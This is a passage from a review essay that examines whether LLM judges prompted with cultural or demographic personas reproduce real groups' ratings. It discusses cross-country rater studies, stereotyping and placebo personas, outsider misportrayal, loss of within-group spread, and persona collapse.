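Ayad and colleagues collected human judgments from more countries. They recruited 60 crowdworkers, five for each of twelve countries, including the United States, Nigeria, Pakistan, Germany and the Philippines. Each worker labelled 31 short scenes in which an AI system may or may not have behaved badly, producing 1,860 labels. The scenes covered eleven questions on which people might reasonably disagree, such as whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes an answer balanced.

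Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenes and fitted them to each country. One from the Philippines concerns *usog*, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting can make a child ill. The AI system rejects the belief and names medical causes, but agrees to record a visit alongside the child's symptoms. Raters were asked whether this reinforced a delusion and could answer yes, partially or no, each with a prewritten reason. The reason for "partially" was that recording the visit still lends the folk story some legitimacy.

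All the countries gave the same majority answer on only one of the eleven questions. On a question about stereotyping, most raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said the behaviour was present, while the majority answer in the other nine countries was that it was partly present or absent. Strictness did not generally follow geography. Ayad and colleagues conclude that a judge built around one universal standard may miss how users in different places react.

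The evidence for differences between cultures is weaker than these results suggest, because raters in different countries never labelled the same scenes. Filipinos judged the AI system's reply about *usog*, while Germans judged a reply on another topic. If the reply Germans judged was more blatant, they would look stricter even if they held the same standard as Filipinos. Giving some of the scenes to raters in all twelve countries would show whether the differences come from the raters or the scenes.

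Chance is the other problem with such a small pool. If 60% of people in every country would answer "partially" to a given scene and 40% would answer "no", most members of a five-person panel would still answer "no" in nearly a third of countries. Combining several scenes per question doesn't remove this noise, and raters within the countries did often disagree. Their average weighted kappa with one another was 0.54 in Nigeria and 0.52 in Egypt, but only 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France. Two French raters agreed little more than they would by chance, so it is hard to speak of a French standard.

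Four judge models labelled the same scenes. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed best with the human majority, with a weighted kappa of 0.633, and Gemini 3 Flash was almost level at 0.631. Gemini gave the majority label 67.7% of the time. These kappas are much higher than the raters' average agreement with one another, 0.28, but a majority label is easier to match than a single person's. The ready-made reasons probably helped too, because they showed both raters and judges what to look for. Agreement might well be lower on a bare transcript.

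All four judges agreed most with people in countries where people agreed most among themselves, such as Nigeria. A low score for France therefore can't be attributed only to the judge misrepresenting French culture. Ayad and colleagues also found that the judges' labels varied less between countries than people's did. This could reflect flattening of cultural differences, but the human labels also vary by chance, because each panel has only five people, who often disagree. Even a judge that applied every country's real standard perfectly would therefore vary less than the panels.

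How much of this applies to cultural personas depends on what the judges knew. The paper alone does not establish whether the prompts named the raters' country. It says that its testing pipeline brings cultural context into the evaluation stage, but its title refers to "culture-blind" judges, and the prompts themselves are left to an online repository. Even if the prompts did not name the country, the scenes contained plenty of local detail. The paper also does not compare judges with and without a persona. The 0.633 is best read as a measure of how much disagreement with local majorities was left for a persona to remove, or for a better persona if the judges already had one.

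Ayad and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Flash to score the behaviour of 13 models in longer conversations, on the 1-to-10 scale. The scores depended heavily on the user's country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias when the scenario named no culture, but 2.72 across the twelve countries and 1.2 for Egypt. The topics of the scenarios also differed, as those without a culture tended to be about American conservatives and progressives, while those set outside the West brought in religion and colonial history.

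The researchers take such differences as evidence that the models behave differently, and they may be largely right. But the judge might be less likely to recognise bias about Egyptian politics than about American politics, which would lower the Egyptian score even if the model were equally biased in both. The earlier check can't rule this out, because the human raters chose among three labels for short scenes and never scored the long conversations. Having a few Egyptian raters score the Egyptian transcripts from 1 to 10 would show whether the 1.2 reflects the model's behaviour or the judge's.

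### Stories from five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. AI models had written the stories about characters from the raters' own community. Each story had four short paragraphs, each with a picture. After practising on 20 stories and discussing their disagreements, raters scored each story from 0 (no cultural relevance) to 100 (a close and authentic fit). Five judge models then scored the same stories on the same scale.

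The judges' prompt named the community and included a profile of the story's main character. It gave the model the role of "a cultural-alignment judge" rather than a member of the community, and instructed it to quote the details that supported its score. This is closer to checking a story against a culture's norms than to role-play.

In the table, rater agreement is the intraclass correlation for a single rater, which is 1 if all raters give identical scores. The last two columns show the range over the five judges. A positive error means the judges scored the stories too high.

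| Community | Raters | Rater agreement | Raters' mean score | Judges' correlation with raters | Judges' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
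| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

The Luo results are very good, and a researcher who had tested only Luo stories might have concluded that the judges could replace the raters. But for the amaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation with the raters remained statistically significant after Ochieng and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The judges' scores may still have been weakly related to the raters', since with 40 stories a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to pass such a strict test.

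Disagreement among the raters explains little of the difference. The two amaXhosa raters agreed with each other as well as individual Luo raters did. An average of two people's ratings is less reliable than an average of six, but correcting for this changes little. The amaXhosa average had a reliability of 0.77, and dividing the best judge's correlation by the square root of that raises it from 0.40 to only about 0.46. The two raters might still have unusual tastes, which this kind of correction cannot detect.

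Xichangana shows a much larger calibration failure than VOIR DIRE found. Its raters thought nearly all the stories represented their community badly, but the judges gave the same stories average scores between about 60 and 70. The raters' scores varied so little (standard deviation 4.5) that the modest correlations are less informative than the error of around 40 points.

In group discussions, the raters explained what was wrong. The stories were in Portuguese, the language of formal writing in Mozambique, but used the gerund in a way that one rater associated with Brazilians. One rater objected to a patient wearing a hat to a medical consultation, which counts as disrespectful. Raters from other communities complained that sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in Kikuyu, Luo and amaXhosa stories, and that one amaXhosa story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as something to eat. Other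 stories contained no mistakes but, one rater said, could have come from "anybody from any culture".

To catch these failures, a judge needs the information that the hat matters or that a local detail is missing, which the community's name alone doesn't supply. The name was not enough for the Xichangana stories, but Ochieng and colleagues did not run the judges without it, so their results don't show how much it helped.

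A correction to the scores would also have to be specific to each community. Subtracting 40 points would bring the judges' average for the Xichangana stories roughly into line but make their scores for every other community badly wrong. The errors differed even within one country. Luo and Kikuyu are both Kenyan communities with stories in English, yet each of the five judges scored Kikuyu stories between 6 and 11 points lower, relative to the raters, than Luo stories. The persona "You are a Kenyan person" would describe both groups of raters equally well, so it would not indicate which error to correct.

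## Whether the persona brings out the group or a stereotype

A faithful persona should move a judge's average rating by as much as the group actually differs from raters in general. If Korean raters find the engineer's blunt email half a point ruder than raters in general do, a Korean persona should raise the judge's rudeness rating by about half a point. A rise of a point and a half would exaggerate the real difference, and a fall would reverse it.

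Occhipinti and colleagues apply this test to demographic groups, such as women or Black raters, within one English-language dataset, and not to national cultures. We therefore can't use their figures to estimate how large the error would be for a Korean or Kenyan persona. The error may arise in the same way, though, because a country persona also gives the model a label and relies on what the model associates with it.

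### A small average effect that hides losses

The test covered 23 open-weight models from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Twenty-two were the base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 models, and the other was instruction-tuned only. They judged how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite workplace emails are and how intimate Twitter posts are. For the 7,210 texts, 971 people had supplied 43,402 ratings. A profile gave one or two attributes in plain words, such as "You are 35 to 39 years old," and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

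With no profile, nearly all the models matched White raters better than Black raters, and every model matched college-educated raters best, so the personas had a lean to correct. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lean in GPT-4o and Claude, whose offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black raters' than from White raters' on a five-point scale.

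On average, however, the personas did little. They improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, with a mean conditioning gain of 0.014. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, five got worse and two stayed the same, so their average gain was near zero. Larger models matched people better without a persona, but adding one helped them no more than it helped smaller models.

The near-zero average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. In the instruction-tuned models, personas improved the match with White raters, men, and people whose education ended with high school or a college degree. They worsened it for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was for Black raters, at 0.033. Most of these losses came from offensiveness ratings, where the loss was 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women, and 0.087 for Black women. A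 loss of 0.074 means the judge's ratings were about 0.3 points further from the group's on the five-point scale. On politeness, personas did not worsen the match for any minority group.

When the prompt was reworded as a mock interview, personas made the instruction-tuned models match all sixteen groups less closely, including White raters and men. The losses for minority groups are therefore better established than the gains for majority groups.

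### How far the ratings moved

The table compares each group's real difference from the overall average with the shift its persona caused in instruction-tuned models. The ratings run from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is a fifth of a point on the original scale.

| Group | Offensiveness: raters | Offensiveness: persona | Politeness: raters | Politeness: persona | Intimacy: raters | Intimacy: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
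| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 | +0.005 | −0.017 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 | +0.048 | +0.030 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 | −0.025 | +0.001 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 | −0.018 | −0.005 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 | +0.011 | +0.009 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the persona raised the ratings by about 1.5 times as much as it should have. Women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else, yet their persona raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but their persona made the judges rate the emails as more polite. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that prompting moves a judge toward a stereotype. For offensiveness, the stereotype is that the named group takes offence more easily.

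Exaggeration alone can't explain why the match with Black raters got worse. A judge that started at the overall average would have been 0.052 below Black raters, and a rise of 0.080 would have brought it closer, to 0.028 above them. On this scale, a shift of 0.080 entirely in the wrong direction would reduce the similarity by 0.080, and the actual loss was 0.074. Most of the shift must therefore have taken the judges further from Black raters, which means they had usually rated the comments too high even before the persona raised their ratings.

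The overall results fit the same explanation. On offensiveness, the more a persona raised a judge's ratings, the more it worsened their match with human ratings (a correlation of −0.93 across judges and profiles). On politeness, the correlation was positive (+0.75) because the judges had rated the emails far too low, at 0.38 on average against 0.58 for people, so nearly any persona that raised the ratings helped. Yet only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed, about as many as expected by chance. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a persona helps when it causes a general shift in ratings that happens to correct an error the judge already had.

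This happened with the Reddit comment, where the man persona also brought the judge closer to the women's ratings. A positive conditioning gain is therefore weak evidence that a judge reflects a group's view, so researchers should also score each persona against the other groups' ratings.

### Comparing one persona with another

Subtracting one persona's shift from another's removes any shift that all personas share. The next table shows these differences, calculated from the figures of Occhipinti and colleagues. A positive number means that the group named first gave higher ratings.

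| Task and groups | Raters | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
| Offensiveness, Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
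| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 | +0.019 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.018 | +0.008 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 | +0.008 |

This changes the verdict in some cases. The Asian persona rated emails as slightly less polite than the White persona did, and the difference was nearly the right size. It failed the original test because both personas raised the ratings, but that rise needn't come from any idea about Asian people. The Black persona did worse on politeness, although its shift looked harmless in the first table. It rated the emails as less polite than the White persona did, whereas Black raters rated them as more polite than White raters did.

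Other errors remain after the subtraction. The difference between Black and White personas on offensiveness is still about 1.5 times the real one. The woman and man personas also still differ, although the real difference is practically zero. The evidence of stereotyping is strongest for women on offensiveness, because an effect common to both personas can't explain why the woman persona raised the ratings while the man persona hardly changed them.

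All these differences are small, with the largest about 0.4 points on the original scale. Some of the human figures are too small to interpret. Men and women both score slightly above the overall average on offensiveness and politeness, which would be impossible if that average were a plain average of the two, so differences of a few thousandths may come from how the ratings were weighted.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

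Personas brought the base models' ratings closer to those of every group, and the gap between their Black and White personas on offensiveness almost exactly matched the gap between human raters. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven effects. They make a good case, because they compare base and instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Perhaps instruction tuning also teaches a model to give more weight to a label in the prompt.

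But the base models also improved because most personas lowered their offensiveness ratings, which were too high without a persona. The White persona lowered them by 0.070 and the man persona by 0.044. On politeness, the base models put the Black and White groups in the wrong order, as the instruction-tuned models did. Better scores for every group therefore don't show that the base models had learned how each group rates.

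Without personas, the instruction-tuned models' similarity to human ratings was 0.077 higher than the base models'. That gap is more than five times what the average base model gained from a persona. An instruction-tuned model with no persona would therefore probably reproduce Black raters' ratings better than a base model with a matching persona.

### The same push on other tasks

Models show a similar pattern when they label hate speech. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 500 posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, with 21 personas and with none. All three models judged the posts more severely than people had, regardless of the persona. With almost every persona, GPT-OSS-120B labelled more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech.

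The personas that matched the human labels best included the man, the White person, the atheist and the right-wing person. These personas also wrongly flagged fewer posts. The right-wing persona probably matched well because it made the model less severe, which brought it closer to the raters in general. The result can't show that the persona was good at imitating right-wing raters, because the dataset doesn't record who the raters were.

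Yang and colleagues did have raters' age and ethnicity for two other tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and answering common-sense questions. The personas changed the labels very little on these tasks. They did harm in some cases, most of all for older African American raters, particularly with Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, report a partial exception. They asked five smaller open models how a person with given attributes would rate a text, and used weighted kappa to measure agreement. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes at all, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that improved agreement, which it did for Qwen and Mistral. On toxicity, four of the five models improved with the right attributes. The largest reported gain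 was Mistral's, from 0.276 to 0.323, when the prompt gave political affiliation and LGBTQ status.

The offensiveness result could be consistent with the losses for Black raters, even though both studies take their offensiveness ratings from the same collection, POPQUORN. The kappa pools all raters, most of whom are White. In the sample that Schäfer and colleagues drew from POPQUORN, White raters gave 3,396 of the 4,500 offensiveness ratings. Naming each rater's race could therefore raise the pooled kappa by improving the match with White raters, even while it worsened the match with Black raters.

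Kamruzzaman and colleagues also tested whether the attributes that best explained differences between people were the ones that helped the models, as one might expect if personas brought out real knowledge of groups. The 25 correlations, one for each combination of model and task, ranged from −0.60 to +0.57, and none was statistically significant. But with only five to nine attributes per task, such a test would detect only a very strong relation.

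*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that persona prompting sometimes shifted predictions systematically in the wrong direction and represented people over 50 poorly. It attributes the effect more to the tendencies of particular models than to the demographic content of the persona.

### Personas with nothing to say

Any sentence added to a prompt might change a rating. To find out how much of a persona's effect comes from its content, researchers can add a placebo, a profile that should make no difference. Schäfer and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Their placebo persona had a height, a star sign, a house number, a favourite colour, and something it enjoyed, such as sleep. They compared ratings of offensiveness and politeness from prompts with this persona to ratings from prompts without a profile.

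On a five-point scale, demographic profiles moved GPT-4o's ratings up or down by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness. For Claude, the averages were 0.16 and 0.21. The placebos also changed the ratings substantially, in some cases by more than the demographic profiles did. So a change in a judge's scores under a persona shows very little on its own.

The placebo's effect was about the same whatever the star sign or house number, but with demographic profiles, Claude's politeness ratings moved further from its usual ones for older personas, from 0.16 points for people aged 18 to 24 to 0.26 for those over 65. Schäfer and colleagues reasonably conclude that demographic profiles have a more systematic effect. However, they ran each prompt only once, so some of the change in both conditions may be ordinary variation between runs.

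The placebo comparison measures how far the ratings moved, not whether they moved closer to those of any human group, so even a systematic effect can be wrong. A stricter test would compare the conditioning gain from a Korean persona with the gain from a placebo, both measured against Korean raters, and attribute only the difference to the persona. Occhipinti and colleagues had no placebo condition, so it is unclear whether politeness ratings generally rose because the prompt named a demographic group or because it included a profile of any kind. Simply adding a profile can't explain the differences between personas, since the prompts differed only in the attribute.

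### When the persona should not matter

Another kind of control keeps the persona but asks a question whose answer shouldn't depend on it. In *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave four models 36 personas, including a thin person, a cleaner and a globetrotter. They then asked the models whether the behaviour in a story from NormAd was acceptable in a named country, or whether a rule of etiquette was accepted in a named region. For example, whether Sarah's formal dress suits a casual visit in Australia depends on Australian customs, not on the persona's weight.

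The personas changed the answers all the same. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the NormAd stories, in percent.

| Persona | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0 |
| Able-bodied person | 56.3 |
| Physically disabled person | 50.7 |
| Man | 57.7 |
| Transgender man | 51.0 |
| Thin person | 57.8 |
| Fat person | 54.6 |
| Travel expert | 58.2 |

Nothing suggests that disabled people know less about table manners abroad, so the lower accuracy seems to reflect prejudice. The wording of the prompts may have encouraged it. One of the three templates included an instruction to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which could lead the model to guess how able a disabled person is. A judge's prompt usually calls only for the persona's opinion.

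Some differences, including the one in the title, did not follow this pattern. The woman persona was more accurate than the man persona on the stories in three models but slightly less accurate in GPT-4o-mini. Mistral's results are hard to interpret because without a persona it got only 16.5% of the three-way questions right, while guessing would give about 33%. It presumably often failed to answer in the required form, and the personas may just have made it follow the format more often.

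People in one country disagree about norms, as the Iranian raters did about young men living alone, and a grandmother and her grandson may well give different answers about a hat at the doctor's. Kamruzzaman and colleagues hold that a norm is universal within its culture and that every persona should ideally interpret it the same way. That ideal fits questions about what a country generally accepts, but it is too strict for a judge whose task is to give the grandmother's own rating.

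### A group as outsiders see it

An error in a persona's ratings is not necessarily a stereotype. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, distinguishes simulated answers that fail to capture what a study is about from answers that systematically misrepresent certain groups. The demographic test shows that ratings moved by the wrong amount. To show that a judge's ratings reflect a stereotype of Black or Korean raters, one would also want to know what other people believe about those raters.

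Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that the misportrayal begins in the training text. People who write about immigration rarely mention being Asian or blind, so a model can't easily connect what they write with those identities. When the words "a blind person" do appear, they are often in a text about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. A prompt that names the group may therefore lead the model to repeat what outsiders write about it.

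To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions from the perspective of each group. The researchers then used six measures to compare each model's answers with those of the group's members and with those of the outsiders.

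Wang and colleagues first asked the models what it is like to have the identity in American society. Across four models and six measures, the answers given for White people were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to White people's own in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because White people seldom mention being White, while others do mention it, and because sighted people often write about people with impaired vision. Political questions gave similar results for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but not for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border".

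Names worked better than labels in some cases. A prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did, perhaps because texts appear with their author's name far more often than with their author's race.

This effect did not appear in the tasks closest to judging. When participants and models explained whether a message was toxic, or reworded a negative text more positively, neither real identities nor personas made much difference to the answers, so there was little for the models to misportray. Wang and colleagues therefore consider annotation one of the less harmful uses of personas. The later results on offensiveness show that personas can distort ratings, but Occhipinti and colleagues collected no outsiders' guesses, so we still don't know whether the woman persona rates comments as men imagine women would.

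The argument also needs adjusting for national cultures, because Americans write about Korea in English, but Koreans write about everything in Korean, which gives a model plenty of text it can connect with Korean authors. If the outsiders' view were the main problem, prompting in Korean should help. In the value surveys, however, English personas matched people better than native-language prompts did, whether or not those prompts included a persona. Either outsiders' descriptions are fairly accurate on such questions, or the models don't connect a language with its speakers' values as readily as one might expect.

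Testing a judge this way would require three sets of ratings of the same emails. Koreans would give their own ratings, Americans would guess how Koreans would rate the emails, and the judge would rate them with a Korean persona. If the judge's ratings were closer to the Americans' guesses than to the Koreans' own ratings, that would be direct evidence that the judge was reflecting an outsider's view of Koreans.

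### Some group differences are real

Groups do differ, so a judge that changes its ratings for a persona may be reproducing a real difference. Black raters gave higher ratings than average on all three tasks in the demographic study. If an instruction-tuned judge had not changed its ratings for the Black persona on offensiveness, it would have missed a real difference, whereas the actual judges at least got the direction right. On intimacy, the gap between the Black and White personas was +0.047, close to the real gap of +0.043.

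Differences between cultures can be much larger, as the American and Chinese scores for the VOIR DIRE images show. A persona that had no effect would leave the judges' scores badly wrong there, and the American personas moved the scores for Chinese images too little. Models can thus overstate a small difference between groups and understate a large one, so a researcher can't correct for stereotyping by scaling down every shift.

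A shift can also match a stereotype and still be correct, as with the Chinese rule about studying hard. A shift counts against a persona only when the group's own ratings don't support it.

An invented case with the engineer's email shows why all the comparisons matter. Suppose Americans rate its rudeness at 3.0 on average, Koreans rate it at 3.5, and Americans guess that Koreans would rate it at 4.5. The judge gives 3.8 with no persona, 4.0 with a placebo and 4.4 with a Korean persona. The word "Korean" adds only 0.4 to the placebo rating, slightly less than the real difference of 0.5 between Americans and Koreans. The final rating is high mainly because the judge was already 0.8 above the Americans with no persona, and the placebo added another 0.2. Without these comparisons, the judge would appear to have a crude stereotype of Koreans, because 4.4 is close to the Americans' guess and almost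 a point above the Koreans' rating.

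## Variation within and between cultures

A judge can match a culture's average rating and still flatten the variation within it by leaving out its members' disagreements. Suppose Koreans rate the rudeness of the engineer's email 3.5 on average and Americans rate it 3.0, with people in both countries using the whole scale from 1 to 5. If half the judge's Korean personas gave a 3 and half gave a 4, and all its American personas gave a 3, both averages would be right. But no Korean persona would find the email harmless or outrageous, as some real Koreans do.

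Another judge's personas might disagree as much as people do but average 3.25 in both groups, which would be flattening between cultures. If the averages were 4.5 and 2.5, the judge would caricature the cultures by widening the gap from half a point to two points. A judge can also combine the errors, for example if its Korean personas all give a 5 and its American personas all give a 2.

### How much people in one country differ

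Country accounts for only a small part of the variation in people's values. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework. On each of four dimensions, 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries and the rest within them. If country accounts for a fifth of the variance and values follow a bell curve, two people from different countries differ, on average, by only about 12% more than two people from the same country. A simulation that gave everyone in a country the country's average values would lose the other four-fifths of the variance.

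Country probably explains even less of the variation among individuals. Taras and colleagues had only the average for each sample, such as a group of students or managers, so their data leave out differences among a sample's members. They cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's own data in which country explained only 1% to 7% of the variance in people's answers. In their own data, occupation accounted for about half the variance in how readily people accept unequal power, even though they sorted occupations into only seven categories. Being a manager may well affect how rude a reader finds the engineer's email as much as being Korean does.

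Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, likewise found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. They used three datasets, the largest covering 62 countries. People who share a value can still apply it differently, but those differences don't seem to depend mainly on country either. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found that when people in different countries gave examples of what a value means in practice, the examples mostly varied more within countries than between them.

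*Worldwide divergence of values* reports that disagreement within countries has also changed over time, growing in some and shrinking in others. Old survey data may therefore give an LLM judge the wrong level of disagreement to reproduce.

Ratings of particular items can follow a quite different pattern from values. The raters of the VOIR DIRE images disagreed much more between pools than within them, but the experts had looked for questions likely to divide the cultures. The French raters of AI behaviour hardly agreed even with one another. Researchers therefore need to measure variation within and between cultures on the task they care about.

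### Why repeated runs agree

Prompting a model a hundred times with "You are a Korean person" does not simulate a hundred different Koreans, because the model computes essentially the same probabilities for the possible scores each time. The temperature setting controls how it chooses among those scores. At temperature 0, it always returns the most probable one. At temperature 1, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so if a score of 4 has a probability of 0.97, about 97 of the hundred runs return a 4. Instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on one score like this, as the ratings of Reddit comments showed.

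Randomly drawing scores from the model's probabilities would reproduce a group's ratings of an item if the probability of each score matched the share of people who gave it. If they don't match, drawing more scores gives a more precise estimate of the model's distribution but doesn't bring that distribution closer to the group's.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested whether a higher temperature brings the spread of simulated answers closer to that of real ones. Each persona described a different real participant in the World Values Survey in about 60 words, including age, country, religion, trust in others and general values. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means they are equally spread out. For a 70-billion-parameter model that Ziaei had trained on survey answers, the ratio was 0.50 at temperature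 0 and 0.51 at temperature 1, and only 3.7% of the answers changed. For a smaller model, 7.1% of the answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distributions of its answers came no closer to those of the real participants.

A temperature above 1, which Ziaei did not test, makes unlikely scores more likely, and a high enough temperature would produce as much spread as needed. But that spread would come from randomness rather than disagreement between people. The man from Chengdu will give most convenience-store dinners a low score, while a random draw may give one dinner a 2 and the next a 5. Much of the disagreement in Ahn and colleagues' repeated survey lasted from one session to the next, but differences created by adding noise to one persona would not last.

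Varied output may therefore not reflect differences between personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, wrote the most varied ones by their main measure. Yet only 17% of the variation in its linguistic features was between personas, and the rest was between texts by the same persona.

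### Spread lost in training

Ziaei traced the loss of spread through the training of one family of models. The table starts with the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, then shows Tulu 3, a series of models that another team trained from it in stages. The last row is a Tulu model that Ziaei trained further on survey answers. All the models answered the same six questions for people in twelve countries. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the United States.

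| Stage | Answers exactly right | Spread retained, five Western countries | Spread retained, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

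Instruction tuning removed about half the spread and hardly improved accuracy. It also opened a gap between the Western countries and the others, and the survey training widened it. The final model retained only 11% of the spread among Nigerians. But models from the Qwen family showed little or no such gap.

The base model spread its answers too widely, and they differed from individual people's answers by 1.12 points on average, compared with 0.93 for the instruction-tuned model. But its answer distributions were closer to the human ones than any other model's in the study.

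The survey training shows why accuracy and spread can conflict. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a persona trust their government and 40% don't. The best guess for each person is that they trust it, which is right 60% of the time but leaves no disagreement. Training a model to match individuals' answers can therefore push it toward the most common one. Ziaei saw this after rewarding a small model for each answer according to how many people in the country had given it. The model could get the highest reward by always giving the most popular answer, and its retained spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

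If the aim is the best single guess for each person, the guesses should vary less than the people do, so a low spread is not always a mistake. Ziaei estimated that a perfect guesser who knew only the personas would retain 31% of the spread on average. The survey-trained model retained much more than that for the Western countries, which may reflect exaggerated effects of the persona as easily as real disagreement. It retained less for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it ignored some differences that the personas did describe.

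When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the survey-trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. The survey-trained model matched 79% of the real answers, but the Kenyan average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. These simulations therefore cannot show how many people in a country condone such violence.

Asking for disagreement directly had mixed results. When Ziaei told GPT-4o to answer as one randomly drawn individual rather than give the most typical or acceptable answer, the retained spread rose only from 0.61 to 0.68. When GPT-4o stated the probability of each answer and a program sampled answers from those probabilities, the spread rose to 1.34. This spread was about right for the question on violence but twice as large as it should have been for a question on the importance of family, on which people mostly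 agree.

### Different personas, similar answers

Giving every simulated person a different description does not always prevent repeated answers. Xiao and colleagues gave each persona 26 attributes, including country, politics, occupation and hobbies, and still found that simulated people who should differ ended up alike, which they call persona collapse.

They compared the personas' answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 people in the United States. One of their measures, coverage, treats each set of 44 answers as a point in space and gives the percentage of real people who have a simulated person close by. It ranged from 6% to 80% across the models. A second measure estimates the number of independent ways in which neighbouring people differ. The human figure was 14.4, while seven of the eight models scored between 4.6 and 7.3. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her,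 scored 22.3 but had the lowest coverage, 6%, so its simulated people varied in ways that real people do not. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped.

The models also used the same personas to rate 131 ethical scenarios from 1 to 5, which is closer to a judge's work. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas on 17 scenarios. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these scenarios, so nearly everyone may agree on some of them. CoSER-Llama-8B used most of the scale on the ethical scenarios, although 84% of its personality answers were a 3. How much a model's answers vary on one task is therefore a poor guide to how much they will vary on another.

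Even where the ethical ratings varied, the personas' assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model. Simulated raters can therefore disagree without dividing along political lines. If the same happened with culture, a judge's Korean and American personas could disagree within each group about the email, yet both groups could have the same average rating.

Models can also respond too strongly to a persona. In the models that followed assigned personality traits most faithfully, personas high on a trait differed from those low on it by more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues call a difference of two "huge" by the standards of personality research. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because research usually compares groups such as men and women, not people chosen for being high or low on the trait itself. If people's scores followed a bell curve, the top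 and bottom thirds would already differ by about four within-group standard deviations. The models still exaggerate the difference, most of all Qwen3-32B, at 13.7 standard deviations.

Training models for role-play lowered their coverage. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on literary characters, had 16% coverage, compared with 47% for the original. Coverage also fell, from 64% to 56%, when Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B similar training.

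### Measuring flattening and caricature between countries

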